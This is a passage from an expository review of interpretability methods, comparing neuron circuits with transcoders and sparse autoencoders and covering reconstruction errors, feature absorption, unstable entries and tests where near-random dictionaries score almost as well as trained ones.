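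More recent evidence suggests that transcoders partly relearn the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, nearly half of the active entries were close copies of single MLP neurons, with similar input and output directions and similar activity. These copies accounted for most of the transcoder structure that aligned with the original MLP layer. Transcoders may still add more in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues had found signs of superposition.

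### What a narrow contrast leaves out

The agreement task tests only how the model chooses between two verb forms. When neurons are scored on pairs of sentences, any neuron with the same activity on both has a $\Delta v$ of zero and can't enter the circuit, even if it helps the model predict that a verb comes next. Holding such neurons at their average over similar sentences preserves much of the information the sentences share. The attention heads also keep working during the test and don't count towards the 200.

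Arora and colleagues addressed part of this by scoring neurons on single sentences instead of pairs. Neurons again formed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, but the test still measured the choice between the same two verb forms.

Narrow data can also make neurons look more specialized than they are. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer whose neurons are shared between Python code and romance novels, and a dataset containing only one of these would hide the sharing. A dictionary should have its greatest advantage over neurons on varied text, where the same neuron represents different features at different times, but the agreement task is too narrow to test this.

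The model's choice between singular and plural depended on about 200 neurons, so many of them probably have a small effect when ablated individually. Neurons were a good basis for finding the circuit because the researchers scored them all and kept a large set. The result therefore doesn't show that tests of single neurons are reliable.

Even 200 neurons are hard to understand as a mechanism. When Arora and colleagues scored the connections between the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80 percent. They say comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

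### Reconstruction errors and altered mechanisms

Dictionaries have problems of their own, starting with the activity they fail to reconstruct. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalized error of about 11.5 percent, with an average of 88 entries active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7 percent with 235 entries active. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with their best dictionary, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. (They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence.)

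To study a particular prompt, researchers add back the activity that the feature dictionary misses as "error nodes", which restore the model's original output exactly but don't explain it. In one example, a user asked Haiku for malware in oddly capitalized and misspelled text. Almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where Haiku's refusal came from.

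A dictionary can also reproduce a model's activity through a different mechanism from the one the model uses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen entries. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to entries in the first layer, which is easier to read. But it left out a loop in the first graph, where Copenhagen and Denmark entries reinforced each other. If the original model contains that loop, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

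The researchers tested for such differences by making the same small changes to the original model and to the version built from the dictionary. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the similarity kept falling over the following layers.

### Splitting, absorption and unstable entries

Larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no entry that was active on all of them. Entries also became less general as the dictionary grew. The researchers worked around this by grouping related entries by hand.

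Absorption leaves gaps in what general dictionary entries respond to. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an entry that responds to American cities except New York and Los Angeles, because more specific entries respond to those two instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages a general entry to stay silent when a more specific one is active. Suppose the activity for New York is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, a "US city" direction $u$ and a "New York" direction $n$. Two separate entries reconstruct it with activities of 1 each, so the L1 penalty is 2. One entry along $(u+n)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it just as well with an activity of $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined entry, and the "US city" entry is silent for New York.

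A researcher who tests only that entry would conclude that the model doesn't represent New York as an American city. Tests of single neurons produce the same kind of false negative. Measuring the original activity along the direction $u$ would avoid the error.

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that different training runs can also produce different dictionaries from the same data. Korznikov and colleagues note that, under weak conditions, the data may not determine a unique sparse dictionary. An entry that appears in only one run may therefore be an accident of training, and retraining with another random seed is a useful check.

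### Dictionaries that barely learn

The strongest challenge to dictionaries comes from tests in which the right answer is known or learning is restricted. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activity from 3,200 known feature directions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on this activity, each with exactly 3,200 entries, and counted the features that had an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

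When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of dictionary explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth kind, which keeps exactly the 20 most active entries for each input, recovered 99.9 percent, so the other three didn't fail because of the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. The best recovered 43 percent of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones.

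Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers instead tested whether standard scores can detect learning. They gave SAEs for Gemma 2 2B random output directions and forced each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
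|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single entry as a probe | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs could, however, learn quite a lot while staying "near random". A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

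The researchers also froze the output directions completely, which is a better test of whether learned directions matter. The share of variance explained then fell to 0.58, and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. These two measures reflect some of what training adds, but probe accuracy does not. At one level of sparsity, the best single entry scored 0.70 with either trained or frozen directions.

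With tens of thousands of entries in the dictionary, some will score well by chance, just as some neurons do in a search of half a million. A high score for the best entry is therefore evidence that the dictionary has found better units than the neurons only if it also beats the best score from an equally large set of random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders, and they present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. The same control, a dictionary with frozen random directions, would also improve the comparison of circuits. If it needed far more entries than a trained dictionary to reach the same faithfulness and completeness, that would be good evidence that training had found units the model uses.
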